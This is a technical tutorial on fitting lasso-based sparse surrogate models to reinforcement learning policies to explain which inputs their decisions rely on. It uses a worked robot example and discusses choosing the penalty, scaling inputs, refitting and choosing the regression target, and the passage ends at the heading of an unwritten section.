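# Sparse surrogate models for explaining which inputs a learned policy depends on

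## Policies, value estimates and surrogates

A sparse surrogate model is a short formula that approximates the outputs of a more complicated system using only a few of that system's inputs. In reinforcement learning, the complicated system is usually a neural network that has learned how to act by trial and error. The formula is meant to show readers which of the network's many inputs its decisions depend on. One way to fit it is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero. The inputs with nonzero coefficients are the *selected inputs*, and the method's usefulness depends on how reliable that selection is.

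At each step, a reinforcement learning system observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. An observation is a list of measured quantities, such as a speed, a temperature or the position of a ball. Each quantity is an *input* (also called a feature or state variable). The *policy* is the learned rule that maps an observation to an action or, in some systems, to a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total future reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones.

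Many training methods also produce estimates of that total. The *state value*, V(s), is the total future reward expected from state s if the system follows the policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the total expected if the system first takes action a, even if the policy would not choose it, and then follows the policy. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes two common designs. A deep Q-network outputs an action value for each available action, and its policy is to take the action with the highest value. An actor-critic system has one network for the policy and another for the value estimates. In either design, an observer can record the value estimates along with the actions and fit a *surrogate*, a simple model of a complex one's outputs, to whichever seems more useful.

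### A robot with four inputs

Take a robot that chooses between two actions, "go" and "brake". It has four inputs: battery charge b, distance d to whatever lies ahead, speed v and temperature t. The inputs are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. They are also standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that b = 2 means a charge two standard deviations above average. Its action values are

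Q(go) = 10 + 3b + 0.6d − 0.3v

Q(brake) = 10 + 3b − 0.4d + 0.2v

The robot takes the action with the higher value. What decides the matter is therefore the *value difference*, the action value of one action minus that of the other in the same state:

Q(go) − Q(brake) = d − 0.5v

The robot goes exactly when d − 0.5v is positive. The constant and the battery term are the same in both values and cancel.

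| Input | Coefficient in Q(go) | Coefficient in Q(brake) | Coefficient in the value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery b | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Distance d | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Speed v | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Temperature t | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With d = 0.5, v = 0.4 and a well-charged battery at b = 2, the action values are 16.18 for going and 15.88 for braking. When the battery is drained to b = −2, they drop to 4.18 and 3.88. The expected reward is about a quarter of what it was, but the gap between the two values is still 0.3, so the robot still goes. The state value, which is the larger of the two action values, also falls by 12 points. Temperature affects neither the values nor the action.

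An input can affect a value estimate without affecting the action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) built a small gridworld in which moving north is the best action from each of four squares. They applied the Shapley value, which divides a model's output among its inputs by averaging how much the output shifts as each input becomes known. Moving north has an action value of 8 from two of the squares and 9 from the other two, which are nearer the goal. With neither coordinate known, the prediction is the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the farther row lowers the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate receives a contribution of −0.5, even though it never changes the action. The calculation correctly explains the value estimate, but it would mislead anyone who took it as an explanation of the behaviour.

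### Why the weights do not show the inputs

The robot's policy needs no surrogate because its formulas fit on two lines. A neural policy with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and two outputs has more than 90,000 weights, and Qing and colleagues describe tracing and explaining a network parameter by parameter as intractable. Ordinary dense layers also connect every input to every unit of the first layer, and training rarely leaves any of these weights at exactly zero. An input that the policy never uses can therefore look much like one that it uses constantly.

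Effects can also cancel in later layers. Ignoring nonlinearities, suppose a temperature reading enters two hidden units with weight 1 each, and the next layer adds one unit and subtracts the other. The reading then has no effect, despite its large first-layer weights. Weights also depend on the units of measurement, so the weight on a distance is a thousand times smaller in millimetres than in metres. Even with no hidden layers and well-chosen units of measurement, ranking the robot's inputs by their coefficients in Q(go) would put the battery first, with a coefficient five times that of distance.

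### Three meanings of "depends on"

Asking which inputs a policy depends on can mean asking whether an input can change the action, whether it helps predict the action, or whether a good policy would need it. The answers can differ for the same input.

A policy *relies* on an input if changing that input alone can change its action. The robot relies on speed. At d = 0.5 and v = 0.4 it goes, but if v rises to 1.2 with everything else fixed, the value difference falls to −0.1 and the robot brakes. It relies on distance in the same way. It does not rely on battery or temperature, because no change to them can change its action.

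An input can help predict an output without helping to produce it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. One version of the Shapley value, which breaks the statistical links between inputs before measuring their effects, assigned no importance to body mass index. Another version, which keeps those links, assigned it some importance because it is correlated with inputs the model uses. Body mass index is a *proxy input* in this example, meaning an input that the model does not rely on but that is correlated with something it does rely on.

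Chen and colleagues find a use for each version. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, and so needs an explanation that is true to the model. When Chen and colleagues tested a model of loan defaults, changing the inputs ranked highest by the link-breaking version lowered the predicted risk far more than changing those ranked highest by the other. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about any one model, and in that setting the version that spreads credit over correlated inputs recovered more of the true genes. Someone explaining a policy, like the loan applicant, needs an explanation that is true to the model.

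"Helps to predict" is ambiguous. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an input that is informative on its own from one that remains informative when the others are already known. A slightly noisy copy of a decisive input is informative on its own but adds nothing once the original is available. An input can also be informative only in combination with another. Suppose a policy acts when exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads. Neither coin alone improves a guess about the action, but together they determine it completely, and the policy relies on both. An input's correlation with the action, whether high or low, therefore doesn't establish whether the policy relies on that input. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring feature importance, likewise distinguishes reliance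 under a particular intervention from statistical dependence in general.

Whether a good policy would *need* the input is a question about the task. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, gave it a formal version, which they call policy irrelevance. Write Q\* for the action values under the best possible policy, and divide the inputs into a group X to keep and a group Y that one might drop. Y is policy irrelevant at a state s if there is a single action a such that

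Q\*(s′, a) ≥ Q\*(s′, a′) for every action a′ and every state s′ that agrees with s on X.

In words, one action is best whatever values the inputs in Y take. Their main example is a simulated taxi with 500 possible states that has to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. The destination doesn't matter until the passenger is on board, because the taxi has to drive to the pick-up point first. After that, it matters in almost every state.

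Jong and Stone describe two complications that affect any attempt to list which inputs are needed. First, if a relevant input appears twice in the observation, each copy is irrelevant given the other, but the pair is not, so inputs cannot always be judged one at a time. Second, an input that a finished policy can do without may still be necessary for learning that policy. In their toy task, the best policy can ignore one input, but a learner that merged the states differing only in that input would settle on an action with a higher immediate reward and a lower total reward. The fact that a trained policy ignores an input is therefore not enough reason to delete the input and train again.

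A policy can easily rely on an input it doesn't need. Beechey and colleagues imagine a vehicle at a junction where turning left and turning right are equally good routes to the destination. The vehicle's policy is to turn left if it observes a road sign and right otherwise. Its choice of turn depends on the sign, but it would perform just as well without it.

In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle is designed to follow the ball, so its position can stand in for the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained deep agents that scored well, and maps of the image regions important to their decisions looked sensible. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, an agent could no longer even catch the ball. This is good evidence that the agent relied on the paddle, though it does not prove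 that the agent ignored the ball. The reliance is a fault because catching the ball does not require knowing where the opponent is. The researchers corrected it with a more transparent design, which let them remove the opponent's position from the inputs to the decision.

The robot's policy relies on distance and speed, and these are also the only inputs that help predict its action. The inputs are independent, so battery and temperature carry no information about distance or speed and cannot improve the prediction. The formulas do not determine which inputs a good policy would need. If the robot should brake earlier in the cold because the floor ices over, a good policy would need temperature, and an accurate explanation should reveal the defect that this policy does not use it.

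### Explaining a policy and training a sparse one

A surrogate describes an existing policy without changing it. This differs from building a policy that uses few inputs in the first place. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that fit an interpretable surrogate to an opaque policy and 54 that train an interpretable policy directly. Half of the 34 surrogates are decision trees and only two are equations, so linear formulas are uncommon among them.

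Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train networks on tasks in which up to 99% of the inputs are pure noise. The first layer of each network has only a limited number of connections, which shift towards the useful inputs during training. With up to 95% fewer weights, these networks clearly outperformed the standard versions of the same algorithms, which is a good reason to train such a policy. However, an engineer can't use this result to explain a dense policy already running on a machine, because that policy may well depend on different inputs.

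Researchers have also used the lasso in reinforcement learning, mostly for a different purpose. Hao, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Feature Selection Makes Batch Reinforcement Learning More Sample Efficient*, use it to estimate how much reward a policy would earn, based on records that other policies may have generated. They run a sequence of lasso regressions, each with targets computed from the rewards and the previous round's value estimates. If only a few features govern how the environment changes, the error depends mainly on the number of those features and hardly on the number of candidates. But this procedure is meant to select features that bear on future reward, so it should include the robot's battery even though the battery doesn't help explain why the robot braked.

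### All states or one decision

A *global* surrogate is a single model meant to cover every state in which the policy acts. A *local* surrogate covers one decision. To build one, the analyst varies the inputs around a particular state, records how the policy responds, and fits a simple model to those responses alone. The robot's value difference is the same linear formula in every state, so both kinds would recover it. For most policies, the two kinds differ. For example, a drone's policy might use altitude only near the ground. A local surrogate for a decision at cruising height would then be correct to omit altitude, but a global surrogate that omitted it would be wrong.

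A global surrogate covers the whole policy but usually disagrees with it in some states. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, trained decision trees to copy the actions of deep agents in Atari games. The agents worked from pixels, while the trees received the positions and velocities of the objects on the screen. On recordings of 25 games of Breakout, the tree chose the agent's action about 92% of the time. The figure was about 94% for Gopher and 87% for Star Gunner. A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces the policy's outputs, and a fidelity figure applies only to the set of states on which it was measured. When the games were set to repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, which made play more varied, agreement fell to about 86% in Breakout and 74% in Star Gunner.

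## How the lasso sets coefficients to zero

A lasso surrogate approximates one of the policy's numbers, such as the robot's value difference, by a weighted sum of the inputs. Fitting one takes five steps:

1. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
2. Query the policy in each recorded state for the number to explain, y.
3. Standardise each input by subtracting its mean over the recorded states and dividing by its standard deviation.
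4. Find the coefficients that minimise the lasso objective.
5. Read off the selected inputs.

For n recorded states, the objective is

(1/2n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where xᵢⱼ is the value of input j in state i and βⱼ is that input's coefficient. The first term is half the average squared error of the surrogate. The second is the penalty, and the penalty strength λ sets its weight. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares. The constant β₀ carries no penalty, so adding 10 points to every output would not change the selection.

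The choice of states in the first step depends on whether the surrogate is global or local. *ReShap* (2026), a method for explaining policies with many inputs and actions, fits its global surrogates to all the states the agent visited, so that they approximate the policy where it operates. For a local surrogate, the analyst can use LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced to explain single predictions of any classifier.

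Tibshirani proposed the lasso in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996) as a compromise between two older methods. Subset selection gives a short formula by dropping some inputs, but small changes in the data can produce a very different formula. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, is more stable but keeps every input.

### Why an absolute-value penalty gives exact zeros

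The reason is easiest to see when the inputs are standardised and uncorrelated. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each input. Write b for the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give the input, which in this case is simply the average of x·y over the recorded states (with x standardised). Up to a constant, the lasso minimises

½(β − b)² + λ|β|

Suppose b = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. Moving β from 0 to 0.1 lowers the first term by 0.045, from 0.125 to 0.08, but adds 0.06 to the penalty, so the objective rises by 0.015. A smaller step also raises the objective, because near zero the first term falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of β while the penalty grows at 0.6.

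Ridge regression replaces λ|β| with ½λβ². The same step to 0.1 now adds only 0.003 to the penalty, much less than it reduces the error. The squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so any input with a nonzero b gets a nonzero coefficient. The ridge solution is b/(1 + λ), or about 0.31 here. Increasing λ moves the coefficient closer to zero, but it never reaches zero.

For the lasso, the slope of the objective at a positive β is β − b + λ. Setting this to zero gives β = b − λ, which is a valid solution only if b is larger than λ. Negative coefficients mirror this. If b lies between −λ and λ, the objective rises in both directions from zero, and the minimum is exactly zero. Together these cases make up the *soft-threshold rule*:

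β̂ = sign(b) · max(|b| − λ, 0)

When the inputs are uncorrelated, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero, whereas ridge regression shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion. Subset selection in this setting keeps the largest coefficients at full size and sets the others to zero.

Tibshirani also gives a geometric explanation. Instead of adding a penalty, one can minimise the squared error with the sum of absolute coefficients limited to t, and each limit small enough to change the solution corresponds to some λ. With two inputs, the allowed coefficients fill a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where one coefficient is zero. The curves of equal error are ellipses around the least-squares solution. The lasso solution is the point where the smallest ellipse to reach the diamond touches it, which is often a corner. Limiting the sum of squared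 coefficients instead gives a disc, which has no corners, so the solution rarely has a coefficient of exactly zero.

One of Tibshirani's illustrations uses 100 noise-free data points from the formula y = 6x₁ + 3x₂. As the budget tightens, both lasso coefficients fall by equal amounts until the second reaches zero and the first reaches 3, after which only the first keeps falling. With two inputs, this path is the same whatever their correlation, but with three or more correlated inputs, the path is less simple. In that case, software typically adjusts one coefficient at a time, applying the soft-threshold rule to the part of the output not explained by the other inputs, and repeats until the coefficients stop changing.

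### The robot's coefficients

The robot's inputs are independent and standardised, and its value difference is d − 0.5v. The least-squares coefficients are therefore 1 for distance, −0.5 for speed and 0 for battery and temperature. The soft-threshold rule gives the following surrogates:

| λ | Distance | Speed | Battery | Temperature | Share of variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
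| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Distance gets a nonzero coefficient when λ falls below 1.0, and speed does when λ falls below 0.5. The coefficients for battery and temperature stay at zero throughout. A reader who saw only the result at λ = 0.6 would conclude that distance alone matters, although the result at λ = 0.3 correctly includes both distance and speed. The choice of λ therefore needs a justification, because it changes the explanation even when the policy stays the same.

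### Choosing λ when the outputs have no noise

In most regression problems, noise in the data justifies setting small coefficients to zero. Tibshirani's main example uses eight clinical measures to predict the level of a protein, prostate specific antigen, in men about to have prostate surgery. Patients vary for unmeasured reasons and the sample is limited, so a measure with no real effect will still correlate slightly with the outcome by chance. A large enough λ removes such measures. In this example the lasso kept three of the eight.

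Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, fit the model to four of them and predict the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set, then pick the λ with the lowest average error. Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016), in *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, proved that under fairly general conditions the resulting model's prediction error shrinks at nearly the fastest possible rate as the data grow.

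However, good prediction does not guarantee good selection. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) discusses a proof by Meinshausen and Bühlmann that the best λ for prediction lets in many noise variables. *Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso* (2012) cites a similar failure even with uncorrelated inputs. The soft-threshold rule suggests that this happens because the λ that removes small coefficients also shrinks large ones, which hurts prediction. Cross-validation therefore favours a smaller λ, which lets some small coefficients back in.

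Cross-validation favours a small λ even more strongly when the lasso is a surrogate for a policy. A policy network usually returns the same values each time it receives the same state, and an analyst can query it in as many states as the simulator will produce. (If the policy picks its actions at random, the analyst can record the probabilities instead.) In the robot example, for any λ below 0.5, shrinkage adds λ² to the mean squared error for distance and another λ² for speed. There is no noise for the penalty to suppress, so nothing offsets this added error. The cross-validation error therefore keeps falling as λ decreases to 0, and the procedure picks the smallest value it is given.

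The outcome is harmless for this robot because the coefficients for battery and temperature stay at zero for every positive λ. These two inputs will correlate slightly with distance and speed in any finite recording, but they can only explain what was left unexplained by shrinking the distance and speed coefficients. That remainder gets smaller along with λ, so it is never enough to bring battery or temperature over the threshold.

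A neural policy's value difference is rarely exactly linear, and in the best linear approximation nearly every input is likely to have a nonzero coefficient, even if it is only 0.003. In a small sample, the part of the output that no linear formula captures behaves somewhat like noise. But its chance correlations with the inputs shrink as the number of states grows, roughly tenfold for a hundredfold increase in states, and the λ needed to suppress them shrinks too. With enough states, cross-validation therefore selects almost every input. A common convention is to take the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of the minimum, but this helps less as the number of states grows, because the standard error also shrinks.

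Something similar can happen with ordinary data. In 17 of 100 experiments in *Safe preselection in lasso-type problems by cross-validation freezing* (2012), the lasso selected very many variables, and in at least one of these the cross-validation error was still falling at the smallest λ tried. *LASSO ISOtone for High Dimensional Additive Isotonic Regression* (2010) studies a related method that fits rising curves instead of straight lines. Even in a simulation without noise, this method gave some irrelevant variables nonzero fits, because the penalty left part of the signal unexplained and that part could correlate with them.

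For a surrogate, λ mainly sets how much detail to leave out, so its value should depend on what the explanation is for. One approach is to choose λ so that the surrogate keeps only as many inputs as a reader can take in. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes LIME this way, as a linear model with at most K nonzero weights. Another approach is to decide how small an effect to ignore. When the inputs are standardised, λ is an amount of output per standard deviation of input, so setting λ = 0.2 for the robot leaves out any input for which a one-standard-deviation change moves the value difference by 0.2 or less. This threshold should be judged against the spread of the output, because multiplying every reward by 100 would also multiply the coefficients by 100.

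Publishing results for a range of λ is probably safest. The robot's full table shows that distance matters most, speed comes next, and the two together account for everything.

Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning* that when a policy is trained with the lasso, too small a λ keeps noisy variables, while too large a λ drops important ones and weakens the policy. In a surrogate, too large a λ harms only the reader's understanding of the policy, so no drop in reward will reveal the mistake.

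### What a zero means

A zero coefficient means that the input adds less than the threshold λ to the surrogate, given the other inputs. Specifically, the product of the standardised input and the surrogate's remaining error, averaged over the states, lies between −λ and λ. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this condition reduces to |b| ≤ λ, where b is the input's least-squares coefficient.

A policy can use an input whose lasso coefficient is zero. At λ = 0.6, the surrogate for the robot's policy is 0.4d, so speed has a coefficient of zero. But at d = 0.5, raising the speed from 0.4 to 1.2 still makes the robot brake.

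The threshold also applies to an average over the recorded states, so an input with a large effect in a few states can have a small b, and one whose effect changes direction from state to state can have a b of zero. The standardisation depends on the recording too. If the robot spends a week in a long corridor where its speed hardly varies, the standard deviation of speed might fall to a third of its earlier value. The coefficient of standardised speed would then be about −0.17 instead of −0.5, and at λ = 0.2 speed would drop out of the surrogate even though the policy had not changed.

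### Units and rare inputs

Without the third step, the choice of units would affect which inputs the lasso selects, because the penalty falls on the coefficient, whose size depends on the unit. Suppose distance has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the analyst centres it but doesn't rescale it. It then enters the surrogate when λ falls below 2. In millimetres it would enter below 2,000, and in kilometres only below 0.002.

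Standardising solves this problem, but there are other ways to scale inputs. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, compared standardising with dividing each input by its largest absolute value. On four real datasets, the lasso selected different inputs under the two methods. The results differed most on triazines, a dataset of chemical compounds, where the five inputs with the largest coefficients after standardisation all had coefficients of zero under the other method.

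Larsson and Wallin mainly study binary inputs, and their result matters for any policy that receives warning flags. Suppose the robot has a bumper switch f that equals 1 on contact and 0 otherwise, and its value difference is d − 0.5v − 2f. Contact lowers the value difference by 2, four times the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in speed. But if contact occurs in only 1% of states, independently of the other inputs, the standard deviation of the switch is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1. The coefficient of the standardised switch is then about −0.2, and the lasso drops it at λ = 0.2. A switch with the same effect that was on half the time would have a standardised coefficient of −1, tying with distance for the largest in magnitude.

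In general, if a flag with effect β\* is on in a share q of the states, the noise-free formula that Larsson and Wallin derive lets it in when

|β\*| · √(q(1 − q)) > λ

Their remedy for the lasso is to divide binary inputs by their variance, q(1 − q), instead of their standard deviation. The condition becomes |β\*| > λ, which doesn't depend on how often the flag is on. Dividing by the variance also makes the estimates more variable when the data are noisy. This should matter less with a policy's noise-free outputs, but there is still little data for estimating the coefficient of a flag that is on in only a handful of recorded states.

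The better scaling depends on the purpose of the surrogate. Dividing by the standard deviation favours inputs that account for much of the variation in the output over the recorded states. Dividing by the variance comes closer to measuring how the output changes when the flag changes, which matters more to an engineer checking whether the robot responds to a collision.

### Shrinkage and refitting

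The penalty also makes the nonzero coefficients too small. At λ = 0.3 the robot's surrogate is 0.7d − 0.2v. It includes the right inputs, but the weight on speed is only two sevenths of the weight on distance, when the true ratio is one half. This can change the predicted action. At d = 0.5 and v = 1.2, the true value difference is −0.1 and the robot brakes, but the surrogate gives 0.11 and predicts that the robot will go.

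A simple correction is to use the lasso only to select inputs, then fit an unpenalized regression to them. For the robot at λ = 0.3, refitting recovers d − 0.5v exactly. At λ = 0.6, where the lasso keeps only distance, refitting raises the coefficient of distance from 0.4 to 1 and the share of variance reproduced from 51% to 80%. The remaining 20% is due to the omission of speed, which refitting cannot restore. Comparing the two fits therefore separates the error due to shrinkage from the error due to omitted inputs.

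Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, showed that refitting has a smaller bias than the lasso and that its error falls at least as fast as the lasso's as the data grow, even when the selection misses some relevant inputs. Hao and colleagues refit for a reason specific to reinforcement learning. Each of their regressions builds on the last, so a small bias in one round can compound over later rounds. They therefore select the features first and then run all the regressions with only those features.

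Refitting also affects the choice of λ. Meinshausen (2007) observed that cross-validation makes the ordinary lasso select many noise variables, and proposed the relaxed lasso, a two-stage procedure that separates selecting inputs from shrinking their coefficients. Lowering λ reduces shrinkage, so when refitting has already removed the shrinkage, cross-validation is less likely to choose a low λ. On a small dataset in *The Relaxed Lasso*, a guide to the glmnet regression package, cross-validation keeps nine variables with the ordinary lasso and seven with refitting, and the error is slightly lower with seven.

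For the robot, every λ from just above 0 to just under 0.5 gives a surrogate that fits perfectly after refitting, so an analyst can choose the largest of these values and keep only distance and speed. If each extra input slightly improves the fit to a neural policy, the analyst still has to decide where to stop adding inputs, even after refitting.

### The adaptive lasso

Another way to reduce shrinkage is to penalise small coefficients more heavily than large ones. Zou's *adaptive lasso* starts from an initial estimate of each coefficient, such as the least-squares value b, and multiplies that input's penalty by 1/|b|^γ, where γ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. With γ = 1 and uncorrelated inputs, the rule becomes

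β̂ = sign(b) · max(|b| − λ/|b|, 0)

Suppose the robot's value difference also contains a temperature term with a coefficient of 0.1. The ordinary lasso needs λ = 0.1 to remove it, which shrinks the distance coefficient to 0.9 and the speed coefficient to −0.4. The adaptive lasso removes it at λ = 0.01 and leaves those coefficients at 0.99 and −0.48. Ordinary lasso software can fit the adaptive lasso if the analyst first multiplies each input by |b| and then converts the coefficients back to the original scale. For this reason, Larsson and Wallin treat the adaptive lasso as a special way of scaling the inputs.

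Zou proved that, for a suitable λ and a growing sample, the adaptive lasso identifies exactly the inputs with nonzero true coefficients. The ordinary lasso can fail to do so when inputs are correlated. Zou's theorem assumes a linear model in which some true coefficients are exactly zero. If nearly every input to a neural policy has a small nonzero coefficient in the best linear approximation, the correct selection by Zou's criterion includes nearly every input. The method then makes it easier to leave out minor inputs, but it doesn't determine how minor an input must be to be left out.

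### Inputs that occupy several columns

Some inputs need more than one column in the regression. If the robot's floor can be carpet, tile or gravel, encoding it takes two columns. Adding the square of distance to capture a curved effect also gives distance two columns. The ordinary lasso treats an input's columns as unrelated, so it may keep one and drop another.

Whether the ordinary lasso keeps a categorical input can depend on how that input is encoded. Suppose two columns encode floor type, and they are standardised and uncorrelated, with least-squares coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4. Another such pair of columns can carry the same information with coefficients of 0.5 and 0. At λ = 0.45, the lasso drops floor type under the first encoding and keeps it under the second, although both encodings give identical predictions without a penalty.

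Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed the *group lasso* to deal with this, building on a proposal by Bakin in 1999. It replaces the absolute value of each coefficient with the length of the group's coefficient vector, which is the square root of the sum of squares. For a group of p columns with least-squares coefficients **b**, and with all columns standardised and uncorrelated, the solution is

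**β̂** = max(1 − λ√p / ‖**b**‖, 0) · **b**

where ‖**b**‖ is the length of **b**. The whole group enters or stays out together. With a single column, the formula reduces to the soft-threshold rule, and the factor √p raises the threshold for larger groups. The floor columns have length 0.5 under either encoding, so floor type enters when λ falls below 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Yuan and Lin found that the ordinary lasso, which judges columns one at a time, often selects more of the original inputs than necessary.

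## Choosing what the surrogate predicts

The robot's surrogate has so far predicted the value difference. An analyst could instead record the state value, the action value of a single action, or the action itself, and fit the same regression to that. The choice of target can change which inputs the regression selects, even with the same policy, states and λ.

### Four targets at λ = 0.4

If Q(go) = 10 + 3b + 0.6d − 0.3v, the soft-threshold rule at λ = 0.4 lowers the battery coefficient from 3 to 2.6 and the distance coefficient from 0.6 to 0.2, and sets the speed coefficient to zero. Applied to the value difference, d − 0.5v, the same rule gives 0.6 for distance, −0.1 for speed and 0 for battery. The robot relies only on distance and speed. The surrogate for the value difference includes both and omits battery, while the surrogate for Q(go) omits speed and gives battery by far the largest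 coefficient.

| Target | Battery | Distance | Speed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State value | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q(go) | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q(brake) | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value difference | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Action (go = 1, brake = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for the state value and the action assume normally distributed inputs, because neither target is a linear formula. The state value, for example, is the larger of the two action values, which works out as

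V = 10 + 3b + 0.1d − 0.05v + ½|d − 0.5v|

The last term has the same value when d − 0.5v is 1 as when it is −1, so it has no linear correlation with distance or speed. The least-squares coefficients for distance and speed are therefore only 0.1 and −0.05.

Battery accounts for most of the variation in the action values. The inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1, so the variance of Q(go) is 3² + 0.6² + 0.3² = 9.45. Battery contributes 9 of this, or about 95%. Its share for Q(brake) is about 98%. An analyst could therefore use 10 + 3b as the surrogate for both action values and report excellent fidelity. But this surrogate gives going and braking the same value in every state, so it can't be used to predict which one the robot will choose.

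Fitting a surrogate to each action value and then subtracting the surrogates only partly solves the problem. The battery terms cancel, but the result is 0.2d, which omits speed. The coefficients of speed in the two action values, −0.3 and 0.2, both fall below the threshold, so each fit drops speed even though the difference between the coefficients would pass. The analyst should instead subtract the action values first and fit one surrogate to the difference.

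### The question behind each target

A surrogate for the state value shows which inputs raise or lower the policy's predicted return. This helps an operator find out why the robot's estimate has dropped by 12 points since the morning. A surrogate for one action value shows the predicted return from taking that action, which helps an engineer check the estimate itself. If Q(go) did not fall as an obstacle came closer, something would be wrong with the estimate.

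To find the inputs a policy relies on, the surrogate should predict either the value difference between two actions or the action the policy chooses. The value difference shows what favours one action over the other, in units of reward, while the action shows what the policy does, regardless of how much depends on the choice.

Even a surrogate for the value difference can mislead if only its coefficients are reported. Suppose a second robot has the value difference 2 + d − 0.5v. At λ = 0.4 the coefficients are again 0.6 for distance and −0.1 for speed, but this robot brakes in only about 4% of states, while the original brakes in half of them. If the constant were 10 instead of 2, the robot would practically never brake, and its action would depend on neither distance nor speed within any realistic range of inputs. A report on the surrogate should therefore give the constant and the share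 of recorded states in which the policy takes each action.

### Fitting the action or its probability

The action row of the table is empty because λ is measured in units of the target, and this target only runs from 0 to 1. With normally distributed inputs, the least-squares coefficients are about 0.36 for distance and −0.18 for speed. Their ratio is the same as for the value difference, but both are smaller in magnitude than the table's λ of 0.4. At λ = 0.1 the surrogate keeps both inputs, with coefficients of 0.26 for distance and −0.08 for speed. When comparing targets, it makes sense to set λ as a fraction of each target's standard deviation.

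A straight line also fits a yes-or-no action badly. Even with no penalty, it explains only about 64% of the variance in the robot's action, although a linear formula determines that action exactly. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which models the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of going divided by the probability of braking) as a weighted sum of the inputs. ReShap uses both linear and logistic fits.

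Logistic regression can fail when the policy is deterministic. If a linear formula separates the two actions perfectly, doubling all its coefficients leaves the predicted actions unchanged and moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The fit keeps improving as the coefficients grow, so without a penalty there is no finite solution. The lasso penalty keeps the coefficients finite, but their overall size then depends more on λ than on the policy. Refitting without a penalty cannot correct this, because the refit has no finite solution either.

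The action also contains less information than the value difference. The robot goes whether the difference is 0.01 or 3, so a surrogate fitted to the action cannot distinguish a near-tie from an obvious choice.

Policies that act at random fall somewhere between the two. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) gives a standard way to turn action values into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T)

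The sum runs over all the available actions. T is the *temperature*, which sets how random the choice is. When the value difference is 0.3, the robot would go with a probability of 57% at T = 1 and 95% at T = 0.1. Dividing the probability of going by that of braking removes the sum, and taking the logarithm gives

log π(go|s) − log π(brake|s) = (Q(go) − Q(brake))/T

The log-odds are therefore a rescaled value difference, and battery still cancels. At T = 0.1 they are 10d − 5v, so λ must be ten times as large to select the same inputs. The log-odds are also a better target for a linear surrogate than the probability, which flattens near 0 and 1.

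### Policies that have no value estimates

Some training methods produce a policy network but no action values. For these policies, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its value. If the policy follows the temperature formula, differences between these logarithms are value differences divided by T. Otherwise, the differences still measure how strongly the policy prefers one action over another, but not how much reward depends on the choice.

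A surrogate for one of the network's raw scores, taken before the network converts them to probabilities, can select battery for the same reason that a surrogate for Q(go) does. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so all the scores can share a battery term that has no effect on the policy's behaviour. Subtracting one score from another removes the shared term.

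If a policy's action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, the analyst can fit the surrogate to it directly. If the policy draws the angle at random from a distribution, the mean is the natural target. An action with several components, such as steering and throttle, needs a separate surrogate for each component.

### More than two actions

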